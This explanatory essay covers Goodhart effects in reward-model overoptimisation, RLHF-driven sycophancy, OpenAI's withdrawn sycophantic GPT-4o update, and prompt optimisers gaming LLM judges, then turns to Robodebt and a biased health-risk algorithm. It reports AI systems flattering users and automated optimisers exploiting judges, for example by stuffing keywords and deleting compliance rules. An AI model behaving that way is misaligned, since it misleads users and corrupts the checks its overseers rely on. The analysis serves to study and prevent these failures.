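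El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate a more familiar kind of mistaken premise. An algorithm recommends content to a user whose stated preferences drift towards what the user has already seen. The designers test 100,000 settings of the algorithm on a model of this user, but their model makes the user's original tastes ten times as resistant to drift as they really are. Across all the settings, scores on the model correlate at 0.8 with the user's real satisfaction. Yet the setting with the best score, 61,099, delivers real satisfaction of only 986, while another setting would have delivered 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang do not regard this toy model as compelling evidence about real systems, but it does show that the top-scoring setting can perform very badly even when scores and real results are well correlated overall.

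*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) concludes from this mathematics that nobody can predict the point where optimisation turns harmful. To do so, developers would need to know the tail of the gap between proxy and goal, and they cannot even write down the goal. The paper argues for a limit on how hard developers optimise general-purpose AI systems, and it calls the strong Goodhart effect a plausible default. The pilot study supports the claim about prediction, but the claim about the default is more speculative because the theorems cover particular distributions and nobody has shown which of them real AI systems resemble.

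People can sometimes find the turning point as they go, even if they cannot predict it. If the firm measures its leading option a second time, a glitched option will almost certainly lose its huge score, and the firm can move on to the next one. This would fix even the search of 10,000 options, and would take only about ten extra measurements. It works because the second measurement's errors are independent of the first's. Repeating the recommendation test on the same mistaken model of the user would not help, because it would give the same score of 61,099 every time.

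## Language models trained and tuned against flawed judgements

Developers who train language models face the same problem as the designers of that recommendation algorithm. They cannot pay people to grade every answer a model writes during training, so they build a statistical stand-in for human judgement and train the model to score well on it. If the stand-in misjudges some kind of answer, it will do so every time that kind of answer comes up in training.

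### How comparisons become a reward

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which starts from a model that has learned to predict text. OpenAI first fine-tunes such a model on ideal responses written by people or existing models, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The result is the base model, meaning the model before anyone optimises it against a reward.

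Annotators then look at a prompt with two possible answers and choose the one they prefer. Developers use many of these choices to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and produces a single number. They usually assume that the choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula:

chance that an annotator prefers answer *y* to answer *z* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*)))),

where *r*(*y*) is the reward for answer *y*. If two answers have equal rewards, the chance is 50%. A gap of 0.5 makes it 62%, and a gap of 2 makes it 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until the formula makes the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible.

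In the last stage the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the base model, so the process maximises

average reward − (1/β) × KL divergence.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the optimised model has moved. It is the logarithm of how many times more likely each answer has become, averaged over the answers the optimised model gives. A large β means a small penalty for movement, so β measures optimisation pressure.

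Best-of-*n* sampling is a simpler way to use the same reward model. The language model generates *n* answers to a prompt, and the user receives the one with the highest score. Like the firm's search among imperfectly measured projects, this method selects among answers using an imperfect measure.

Some developers replace the annotators with another language model or with an automatic check, such as a set of software tests. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) argues that each substitute has its own gap between what it scores and what developers intend. A model used as a judge passes on its own blind spots to the model being trained. A check of only the final answer to a mathematics problem gives full marks to a lucky guess with invented reasoning.

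### True quality rises, then falls

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens as a language model is optimised harder against a reward model. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores, the "gold" reward, as the truth. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its choices between pairs of answers. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and compared the proxy's scores with the gold reward.

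The gold reward rose at first and later fell, while the proxy's score went on rising. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, and *a* and *b* are constants that depend on the proxy, the curves that fitted the gold reward were

best-of-*n*: *d*(*a* − *b d*)

reinforcement learning: *d*(*a* − *b* log *d*).

The constant *a* describes the early gain, and *b* describes how quickly it wears off. The best-of-*n* curve peaks at *d* = *a*/2*b* and returns to the base model's level at twice that distance. The divergence for best-of-*n* is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which grows very slowly with *n*. So if quality peaked at 100 answers per prompt, then by the formula it would return to the starting level at about five million. Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results of an experiment with up to 60,000.

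Beyond the peak, heavier optimisation amplifies the proxy's errors. Larger proxies had a smaller *b*, so quality held up for longer. Reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Quality peaked at almost the same distance for language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, despite the difference in size. The KL penalty had the same effect on quality as stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their training settings.

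They blame regressional Goodhart for reducing the early gain and mainly extremal Goodhart for the later fall, though heavy-tailed errors could also produce a fall. In an extremal case, for example, longer answers may always be better among those the annotators saw. The reward model then learns to favour length, and optimisation produces answers far longer than any the annotators saw.

Collecting new judgements during training should delay the fall in gold reward. Suppose developers split a distance *d* into *k* equal stages and train a new reward model on new comparisons before each stage. If *a* and *b* stay the same and the distances are additive, the reinforcement-learning formula gives a final gold reward that is *b d* log *k* higher than with a single stage. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction, and they expect it to fail when the stages become too short.

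The reinforcement-learning curve also appears in methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements to measure quality and found that the formula for this curve had half the typical error of a simple quadratic. Correcting for answer length did not remove the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

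Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far developers can safely optimise with a given amount of data. They prove that, in a simplified model where true rewards follow a bell curve, the gain over the base model can be at most

σ √(2 × min{*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*)}).

Here σ is the standard deviation of true rewards, *K* the permitted KL divergence, *M* the number of comparisons, and *p* the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once *K* exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the base model cannot raise the ceiling but can still exploit errors in the proxy. The logarithm also means that adding comparisons raises the ceiling slowly. If *p* is 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only 37%.

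Their experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. For the smallest proxy, the best achievable gold reward closely followed the square root of log *M*, with an R² of 0.992, where 1 is a perfect fit. A straight line in *M* had an R² of only 0.571, but the plain logarithm fitted almost as well, at 0.990, so the evidence for diminishing returns is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula. Aouad and colleagues found each peak by checking the gold reward. Developers have no gold reward, so they would need new human judgements to know where to stop. The experiments did not use human preferences or train a language model.

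### When annotators reward agreement

Gao and colleagues defined the gold reward as correct, so every error in their experiment came from learning it imperfectly. They acknowledge that human annotators are a second source of error, because people sometimes choose an answer that only appears to be what they want. Collecting more comparisons does not remove a bias that the annotators share.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse one such bias, a preference for answers that agree with the user. They consider prompts that state or imply a false belief. Let *A* be 1 if an answer endorses the belief and 0 if it does not. They assume that optimisation finds the exact maximum of average reward minus the KL penalty. The optimised model then gives each answer with its base-model probability multiplied by exp(β*r*) and divided by *Z*, a number that makes the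 probabilities add up to one. It follows that

agreement after optimisation − agreement in the base model = Cov(*A*, exp(β*r*)) / *Z*.

The left side is the change in the probability that the model endorses the false belief. On the right, *r* is the learned reward for an answer, β is the optimisation pressure, and exp(β*r*) is the exponentially weighted reward. *Z* is the average of exp(β*r*) over the base model's answers. Cov is the covariance between agreement and exp(β*r*) over the same answers, and it is positive when answers that agree with the false belief tend to have above-average values of exp(β*r*). Since *Z* is always positive, agreement rises exactly when this covariance is positive. The average change over a set of prompts is the average of the right side over those prompts.

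The proof starts with the average of *A* after optimisation, which equals the base model's average of *A* × exp(β*r*), divided by *Z*. Subtracting the base model's average of *A* gives the base model's covariance between *A* and exp(β*r*), divided by *Z*, because covariance is the average of a product minus the product of the averages.

When optimisation pressure is weak, exp(β*r*) is close to 1 + β*r*, so the change in agreement is approximately β × Cov(*A*, *r*). A little optimisation therefore increases agreement on a prompt if the base model's agreeing answers have a higher average reward than its other answers.

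In the simplest case, the model can give only two answers, one that endorses the user's false belief and one that corrects it. The base model agrees 30% of the time, and agreement earns 0.5 more reward than correction. If the reward for correction is set at zero, a pressure of 4 gives *Z* = 0.3 × exp(2) + 0.7 = 2.92. The covariance is 0.3 × 0.7 × (exp(2) − 1) = 1.34, so agreement rises by 1.34/2.92, or 46 percentage points, to 76%.

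| Base model agrees | Extra reward for agreeing | β = 1 | β = 4 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.5 | 41% | 76% | 98% |
| 30% | −0.5 | 21% | 5% | 0.3% |
| 1% | 0.5 | 1.6% | 7% | 60% |

By the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 0.5 means that annotators prefer the agreeing answer in 62% of comparisons. Although the annotators are divided, a model optimised at a pressure of 10 agrees almost every time. If the gap is reversed, the same optimisation nearly eliminates agreement. Higher pressure moves the model further in the direction set by the sign of the gap.

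The last row shows that the bias affects a confident base model less. Shapira and colleagues write that the effect virtually disappears when the base model almost never agrees. The table supports this at moderate pressure, but at a pressure of 10, a model that starts at 1% still reaches 60%.

With more than two possible answers, the average reward can wrongly predict the effect of strong optimisation pressure. In a variation on an example from the paper's appendix, every correcting answer earns 1, while 99% of agreeing answers earn 0 and the remaining 1% earn 3. Correcting answers have the higher average, 1 against 0.03, and at a pressure of 1 agreement falls from 30% to 16%. At a pressure of 4 it rises to 93%, because the rare high-scoring answers are weighted by exp(12), which is large enough to outweigh everything else. A developer who had compared only the average rewards, or tested only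 light optimisation, would have expected agreement to fall.

### Where the bias comes from

Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one can create a reward gap between them. Shapira and colleagues therefore define annotator bias as the average log-odds that an annotator prefers the agreeing answer in these pairs. If the annotators' choices fit the Bradley–Terry formula exactly and the reward model learns from unlimited data, this average equals the gap in mean reward. If the formula fits only roughly, a large enough bias still guarantees that agreeing answers receive a higher mean reward.

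A reward model can favour correction on average even when agreeing answers win most comparisons. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, while the tenth is so absurd that it wins only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers then win 54% of all comparisons, but their average log-odds of winning is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09, so the reward model slightly favours correction.

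Annotators might favour agreement because it seems supportive or spares the user embarrassment. Shapira and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Sharma and colleagues, which found that people were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs, even after allowing for truthfulness. Annotators may also share the user's misconception, so Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. They have not tested this. The bias follows whatever the user believes, so including prompts from both sides of a debate would not cancel it.

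### How common the reward gap is

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement, using questions from standard factual tests with added pressure from the user. In some prompts the user suggested an answer but said they were unsure, and in others the user challenged the model's first reply with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" For each prompt, the researchers generated 64 agreeing answers and 64 correcting ones, then scored them with three public reward models of about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters.

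The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The share was similar for all three reward models, so a larger one did not help. On most prompts, the correcting answers had the higher average reward, and the theory predicts that optimisation will reduce sycophancy on those prompts.

As predicted, increasing *n* in best-of-*n* sampling made the chosen answers more sycophantic on prompts where the average reward favoured agreement, and less sycophantic on the others. This is a modest test, because picking answers by a score that favours agreement will almost certainly increase agreement, but it does show that a gap in average reward measured on one model's answers carries over to another's. A model trained by reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than the version it started from, though this separate comparison involved only one pair of models.

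The 30–40% figure is also less certain than it looks. Shapira and colleagues produced the two kinds of answer by telling the model either to support the user's view or to put accuracy first. They acknowledge that the reward models may have responded partly to the encouraging tone of the supportive answers. Some prompts also contained no false belief. In one type, the user suggests the correct answer, and one example asks for the model's favourite colour and proposes blue.

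### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest change that stops optimisation from increasing agreement. On prompts with a false belief, developers would subtract a penalty λ from the reward of every agreeing answer, where

λ = max{0, (1/β) log(*m*₁/*m*₀)}.

Here *m*₁ is the average of exp(β*r*) over the base model's agreeing answers, and *m*₀ is the average over its other answers. Among all models that agree no more often than the base model, this penalty gives the one closest, in KL divergence, to the model that ordinary RLHF would produce.

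In the two-answer case, the penalty is 0.5 at every pressure, which cancels the gap and leaves agreement at 30%. The optimised model therefore neither amplifies nor reduces the base model's sycophancy. If agreement already earns less than correction, the penalty is zero.

To apply the penalty, developers would need to know which prompts contain a false belief, since penalising agreement with true beliefs would do harm. They would also need to detect agreement reliably, which is difficult because a model can endorse a view through its choice of facts without stating it. The detector would be a proxy, and the training process could exploit its mistakes. Calculating a separate penalty for each prompt would take too much computation, so Shapira and colleagues suggest a single average value, which would be too high for some prompts and too low for others. They did not test the method. They report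 that Papadatos and Freedman reduced sycophancy in 2024 with a similar penalty under best-of-*n* sampling, but it is not known whether the minimal version preserves more of RLHF's benefits.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

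OpenAI said the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also said that user feedback can favour agreeable responses, and that the model's memory of earlier conversations sometimes made the problem worse.

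A hypothetical example shows how a moderate change in weighting could do this. Suppose the primary signal rewards agreement 0.5 less than correction, and the thumbs signal rewards it 1 more. With weights of 80% and 20%, the combined reward for agreement is 0.2 lower than for correction, but with weights of 60% and 40% it is 0.1 higher. At a pressure of 10, a base model that agrees 30% of the time would end up agreeing 5% of the time under the first weighting and 54% under the second.

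OpenAI's tests before the release did not reveal the problem. Its automatic evaluations looked good, but none of those used to decide on deployment measured sycophancy. A small user trial also went well, but it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, the same kind of data used in the new reward, so a bias towards agreement would have raised both the trial results and the reward. Some expert testers, whose assessment was more independent, had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because users had liked it, and later called this "the wrong call". It promised to add sycophancy tests and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the metrics are good.

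The episode fits the mechanism that Shapira and colleagues describe. It also resembles the situation in their untested conjecture, because the person who presses the thumbs-up button is usually the one who wrote the prompt. But OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and its account includes no experiment that removed only the thumbs signal. In its first statement, the company had said that it "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*).

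### Rewriting prompts to please an automatic judge

Automated systems can optimise against a flawed judgement without training a model. Many companies give language models long written instructions, or prompts, which a second model can rewrite automatically. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of running loops that rewrite prompts this way in contract analysis, legal compliance and software code assessment. Each loop tests the current prompt on a set of cases and scores the results, often with a language model as judge. An optimiser then proposes a new prompt, which the loop keeps if the score improves.

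In one compliance test, human reviewers had marked contract clauses as violations or not, but the software that imported their decisions looked for a particular piece of text and recorded "no violation" whenever it was missing. An agreement without its mandatory tax clauses was therefore labelled compliant in the test set. The system correctly reported the missing clauses, but the judge counted this as a false alarm, which the optimiser eliminated by deleting the tax-compliance rules from the prompt. The wrong label alone would have lowered the system's score by one mark on one test, but the optimiser's change removed the instructions for checking the tax clauses in every later contract.

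In another case, a language model rated software on a scale of 1 to 5, and an optimiser rewrote the model's instructions to bring its ratings closer to reference scores. In an early prototype, one rewrite replaced the whole scoring rubric with a placeholder. The model's replies no longer contained ratings, so the surrounding software filled in a 3 for every quality. The original instructions had produced scattered 4s and 5s, and a constant 3 was closer to the reference scores on average. The mean error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, so the optimiser selected the new instructions, although the ratings no longer distinguished good code from bad.

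The optimiser could also exploit a weakness even when there was no faulty label or software error. When the system reviewed contracts, a judge compared its explanations with those of human reviewers and gave a lot of weight to certain keywords. The optimiser rewrote the prompt so that every explanation began with a standard passage full of those words. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system became no more accurate at finding defects.

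Wahi also tried to improve the code judge by rewriting its rubric. After four rounds of changes, the number of code directories for which the judge matched the reference score exactly fell from 25 of 54 (46.3%) to 23 (42.6%). Requiring the judge to write its reasons before its score, with no change to the rubric, raised the number to 28 (51.9%). This last change may well have helped, but three more matches than at the start is weak evidence.

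### Held-out cases and fixed checks

One remedy is to keep some test cases away from the optimiser. Wahi's system divides the cases once, at the start, gives the optimiser only the training cases, and records only the overall pass rate on the others. If training scores rise while held-out scores stay flat or fall, the new prompt is probably fitted to the quirks of particular cases. The code judge illustrates the risk, since a prompt tuned on 15 directories matched the reference scores for 80% of them but for only 51.9% of the full 54.

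In Wahi's largest set, a round of optimisation raised the pass rate by 11.1 percentage points on the 81 training cases and by 10.5 points on the 19 held-out cases. Wahi considers this the only result that supports a claim of general improvement. However, the held-out gain is only two cases, and repeating an unchanged test typically changed the result by up to one case.

Held-out cases reveal memorisation, but they are much less useful when the scoring is wrong. If the same judge grades the training and held-out cases, filling answers with keywords that the judge overrates raises both scores. If the same faulty software imported all the labels, a model may score well on the held-out cases by repeating the software's errors.

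The second remedy is a set of fixed acceptance checks that no language model can overrule. Before a reviewing model sees a proposed change, ordinary software limits the number of edits and new examples, looks for instructions to open files or run commands, and confirms that the prompt still produces output in the required format. The system then reruns the tests and reverses any change that lowers the training pass rate. Wahi lists 13 rejections or reversals in about fifty rounds of optimisation. In six of them, the reviewing model had approved a change that made results worse, in one case cutting a pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. The list also includes the gutted rubric, although Wahi writes elsewhere that only a human audit caught it.

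A format check would stop another rubric from losing most of its content, but such checks might not have prevented the deletion of the tax rules. Deleting a few rules can be a small edit that leaves the format intact, and this deletion raised the score because the label was wrong. To catch the error, someone would have had to compare the label with the reviewer's written comment, which in some of the affected cases explicitly described the clause as a violation.

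Wahi's study is a single-author field report on a system Wahi helped build, with no comparison to a similar system that lacked the safeguards. Each pass rate comes from a single run, and all the models belong to one commercial family. The test sets range from 9 to 100 cases, and most have fewer than 20. For 39 of the 54 code directories, the reference scores came from another language model that Wahi's team had calibrated against human experts. The incidents show that these failures can happen in working systems, but not how common they are.

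## Mistaken rules applied automatically to many people

In Wahi's compliance test, a wrong label led an optimiser to change the instructions for every later contract. A government agency or a hospital can spread a mistake just as widely without an optimiser, by writing it into a rule that a computer applies to everyone. An official's misreading of a payslip affects one case, but a program with a faulty way of reading payslips repeats the error in every similar case.

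### Errors that do not cancel out

Suppose officials calculate 10,000 debts by hand. Each figure is typically wrong by A$100, but the errors are independent and equally likely to overstate or understate the debt. Most of the errors offset each other, so the total is typically wrong by only about A$10,000, or A$1 per debt. If a program instead overstates every debt by A$100, the total is A$1 million too high.

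If errors average *b* and have a standard deviation of σ, the total error over *n* cases averages *nb*, with a standard deviation of σ√*n*. The part of the error that all cases share grows in proportion to the number of cases, while the part that varies randomly between them grows only with the square root of that number.

This cancelling out matters more to a finance ministry than to the people who receive the bills. Someone who pays A$100 too much gains nothing from a stranger's undercharge. For individuals, the bigger advantage of scattered errors is that a second opinion can catch them. If two officials each wrongly find a debt in 10% of cases, and their mistakes are independent, only 1% of people still face a false debt after both reviews. If both officials apply the same mistaken rule, the figure stays at 10%.

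### How Robodebt worked

The Australian government began the scheme commonly called Robodebt in 2015 to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. The scheme relied heavily on "income averaging", which, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, did not give accurate results or comply with social security law.

The law bases a person's benefit on what they actually earn each fortnight, but the tax office holds income figures from employers that may cover a whole year. The Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, compared these figures with the income that recipients had declared, and told recipients to go online and explain any discrepancy. If they did not respond, could not explain it, or agreed with the employer's figure, the system divided that figure evenly among the fortnights in the period, on the assumption that people earn the same amount every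 fortnight. If the averaged income was too high for the benefit the person had received, the department demanded money back.

Data matching and averaging both predated Robodebt. According to the Commission's overview, reproduced in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), the department had previously used discrepancies to choose about 20,000 files a year for manual review, picking those most likely to involve an overpayment. A compliance officer checked each file, contacted the recipient and, if that did not settle the matter, required the employer to provide more detailed pay information. Officers seldom used averaging, and when they did, the recipient had often agreed to it. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) notes that averaging was legitimate when other evidence showed that the person's income had been regular.

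Robodebt removed most of these checks. The department no longer asked employers to confirm the figures before it raised a debt, and it planned to run most cases online with as little staff involvement as possible. It deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number off its letters. Recipients now had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Those who failed could also face a 10% penalty. The original plan covered 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, about 14 times as many as officers would have reviewed by hand.

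### The averaging error

Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses the job and claims benefits for the remaining 13 fortnights of the year, truthfully reporting no income. The employer reports A$26,000 for the year. Averaging that over 26 fortnights gives A$1,000 for each, so all 13 truthful reports of zero look false.

The size of the resulting debt depends on the benefit's rules. The table uses an invented benefit of A$500 a fortnight, which falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$100.

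| Per fortnight | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged income | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit received | none claimed | A$500 |
| Benefit due on averaged income | none claimed | A$50 |
| Apparent overpayment | A$0 | A$450 |

The apparent debt is 13 × A$450, or A$5,850, and a 10% penalty raises it to A$6,435. The person actually owes nothing.

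Averaging gives the correct total for the year because it understates income in the first half by as much as it overstates income in the second. But the person claimed no benefit in the first half, so only the overstatements affect the debt.

Averaging can still give the wrong entitlement for someone who claims all year. Under the invented rules, someone who earned A$2,000 every other fortnight would be entitled to A$6,500 over the year, but averaging their income would reduce that to A$1,300. Averaging can also err in the recipient's favour. If someone earns A$200 every other fortnight and reports none of it, they are overpaid by A$650 over the year, but their average income of A$100 a fortnight implies no overpayment.

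Peter Whiteford, a professor at the Australian National University, analysed income averaging for the Royal Commission. In The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, he explains that people who do not work standard full-time hours are unlikely to have stable earnings. Students are especially likely to have uneven earnings over a tax year because the tax and academic years do not coincide. Whiteford pointed out the flaw in 2017 and, according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*, thought at the time that "they can't possibly have done that".

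### Warnings before and after the launch

Officials knew of the problem before the scheme began. In 2014 Human Services compared averaged debts with manually calculated ones and found that just over 95% differed, according to a summary by the Attorney-General's Department. This shows that averaging was unreliable, but the summary does not give the size or direction of the differences, so we cannot tell from it how much people were overcharged. That year, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the legislation, advised that a debt calculated by averaging might not be consistent with the law.

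Social Services said the law would have to change. Human Services instead removed the references to averaging from its proposal, and the version that went to Cabinet ministers stated that the method of assessing income would stay the same. The Commission found that one official had set out to mislead Cabinet.

During pilots in 2015, about 60% of recipients did not respond to the department, far more than the budget had assumed. Because the department used averaging when people did not respond, the pilots indicated that averaging would be the usual method, although officials repeatedly defended it as a "last resort". By 27 January 2017 the department had raised averaged debts against 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

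The speed of the launch left little time to learn from early cases. In September 2016 the department went from a trial with about 1,000 recipients to sending 20,000 notices a week. By December newspapers were reporting many demonstrably wrong debts, and the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare organisations, had written to the minister about averaging. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* reproduces the Commission's conclusion that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme at the start of 2017.

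Several bodies could have stopped Australia's Robodebt scheme, which calculated welfare debts by averaging people's annual income across fortnights. In March 2017 a tribunal member ruled that averaging did not provide enough evidence for a debt, and other members reached similar decisions. The Department of Human Services corrected those individual cases but kept using the rule. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, considered the scheme's legality, but Department of Social Services officials first withheld legal advice from 2014 that averaging was not permitted, then gave a false explanation for that advice. In 2018 a draft opinion from an outside law firm also found that averaging was not permitted, but Social Services never had it finalised.

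The government stopped raising debts solely from averaged income in November 2019, after the Solicitor-General advised that such averages could not prove a debt without further evidence of steady earnings. It closed the scheme on 30 June 2020.

### What the computer contributed

Robodebt amplified the flawed assumption behind income averaging, which had done much less damage when officers used averaging rarely and checked it against other evidence. Automation was only part of the cause. Before the online system was ready, the department ran a manual version that also raised debts from tax data when recipients did not respond, and this alone greatly increased the use of averaging. Making the average the default and requiring recipients to disprove it would have caused harm even if clerks had done the calculations. Automation then allowed the department to send far more letters than its clerks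 could have handled.

Restoring a human step did not solve the problem either. In 2017 the minister, Alan Tudge, required a manual step before the system used averaging to calculate a debt. Yet the department still used averaging for roughly 52% to 66% of debts in the financial years from 2017–18 to 2019–20, according to the Attorney-General's Department. An official who has to follow a mistaken rule will reach the same mistaken result, even without relying too much on automated advice.

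The savings forecast contained a separate error. The government expected the wider package of measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt. Planners seem to have assumed that hundreds of thousands of past discrepancies represented large unpaid debts. But officers had already reviewed the 20,000 or so most promising files for each year, and these had probably yielded most of the money. Because those files were chosen for their promise, using them to predict the value of the rest would produce an overestimate.

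### Debts, refunds and compensation

According to the Commission's overview, the government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. The two sums probably overlap. *Accountability and justice*, a document calling for a Royal Commission, estimated that the scheme raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, and that the government pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million.

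People received about A$112 million in separate compensation in 2022 under an earlier settlement, according to *New robodebt class action settlement* by Services Australia, the agency that succeeded Human Services. That settlement did not take account of information the Royal Commission later uncovered, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). On 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million, an average of A$3,800 for each of the roughly 125,000 registered claimants. The government will also pay A$13.5 million in legal costs and up to A$60 million to administer the settlement, bringing the new total to A$548.5 million.

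SBS News puts the government's total cost at more than A$2.4 billion. This is close to the sum of the written-off debts and the two settlements, so much of it may be money the government was never owed. Using a different calculation, the Commission estimated that the government had spent A$971 million on the scheme, including the cost of implementing and administering it. Shorten, the minister responsible in 2023, quoted this estimate in *Transcript by The Hon Bill Shorten MP*.

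These sums do not measure the distress the scheme caused. The Commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide after being pursued under the scheme, and was confident that there had been other such deaths.

### A health algorithm that predicted cost

Many American health systems offer extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments, to patients with complicated needs. Some choose these patients using commercial software that gives each person a risk score. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines one widely used program at a large teaching hospital, using records from 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as white.

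The hospital wanted to find the patients with the greatest medical needs. The software used the predicted cost of each patient's care over the following year as a proxy for need. It did not use race as an input, and patients with the same score went on to have similar costs whatever their race. But Black patients cost about US$1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had less access to care. Black patients were therefore sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, above which the hospital automatically identified patients for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

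A simplified example shows why the error consistently disadvantages one group. Suppose one group's care costs 20% less than another's at every level of need, and a programme accepts anyone with predicted costs above US$10,000. Patients in the lower-cost group then qualify only if their needs would cost more than US$12,500 in the other group, so every one of them has to be 25% sicker by this measure.

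Obermeyer and colleagues estimated the effect on selection in two ways. In a simulation, they replaced the healthiest white patients above the threshold with the sickest Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those above the threshold rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. They also trained new models on the hospital's data to predict different outcomes. The highest-risk group was 14.1% Black when the model predicted cost and 26.7% Black when it predicted active chronic illnesses. The second comparison is a better guide to the effect of changing the proxy, because a real program has to select patients before it knows how ill they will be.

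Doctors, who could take other information into account when deciding whom to enrol, corrected only a small part of the bias.

The researchers then contacted the manufacturer, which confirmed the result in its own national data on about 3.7 million patients. Black patients in these data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Together, the researchers and the manufacturer found that predicting a combination of health and cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758. The test used existing data, so it did not show how much patients' care would improve. In 2024 the US Department of Health and Human Services adopted a rule requiring health providers that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to identify and reduce discrimination from the decision tools they use.

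### Whether these are Goodhart effects

Both measures were wrong from the start, and gaming did not cause them to fail. Benefit recipients did not change when they worked to mislead an averaging formula, and patients did not spend less to look healthy. Optimisation did not cause either core mistake, so neither is a Goodhart effect in Manheim and Garrabrant's strict sense. Robodebt's output also did not change the tax records it relied on, whereas predictive policing can change crime records.

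The way Robodebt selected people added to the damage. It averaged the income only of people whose tax records and declarations disagreed. Someone with a steady, fully declared income would usually show no discrepancy, while an honest person who had worked half the year could show a large one. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 recipients, 900 have steady incomes and report them, 80 have uneven incomes and report them, and 20 conceal income. If matching picks out the last two groups, averaging will be wrong for 80 of the 100 people it is applied to, although uneven earners are only 8% of all recipients. A search for discrepancies can thus concentrate the cases in which the assumption of steady income is false.

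The health software has a related problem. Suppose medical need follows the same bell curve in two groups, but one group's predicted costs are a quarter of a standard deviation lower at every level of need. A threshold that admits half of the higher-cost group admits 40% of the lower-cost group, and one that admits 3% of the higher-cost group admits only 1.7% of the lower-cost group. The error for each patient is the same at both thresholds, but the lower-cost group's relative chance of admission is much lower at the stricter one. Choosing by cost may still find sicker patients than choosing at random, so the program can serve patients as a whole while treating Black patients unfairly.

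Goodhart's law may apply better to the management of Robodebt than to its debt formula. Goodhart had observed that authorities with a target may overlook problems they can plainly see, and Robodebt officials were under intense pressure to deliver savings. Averaging was inaccurate regardless of the savings target, but the target gave officials a reason to keep using it.

### Whether uniform mistakes are easier to repair

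Sendhil Mullainathan, one of the researchers who studied the health software, made a serious argument for uniform rules in a newspaper article, *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People* (2019). Researchers can run many cases through a program and compare the results, but a person's reasons for a decision are much harder to examine. Once researchers find a fault, changing the program corrects every future decision, whereas retraining thousands of officials or doctors may change little.

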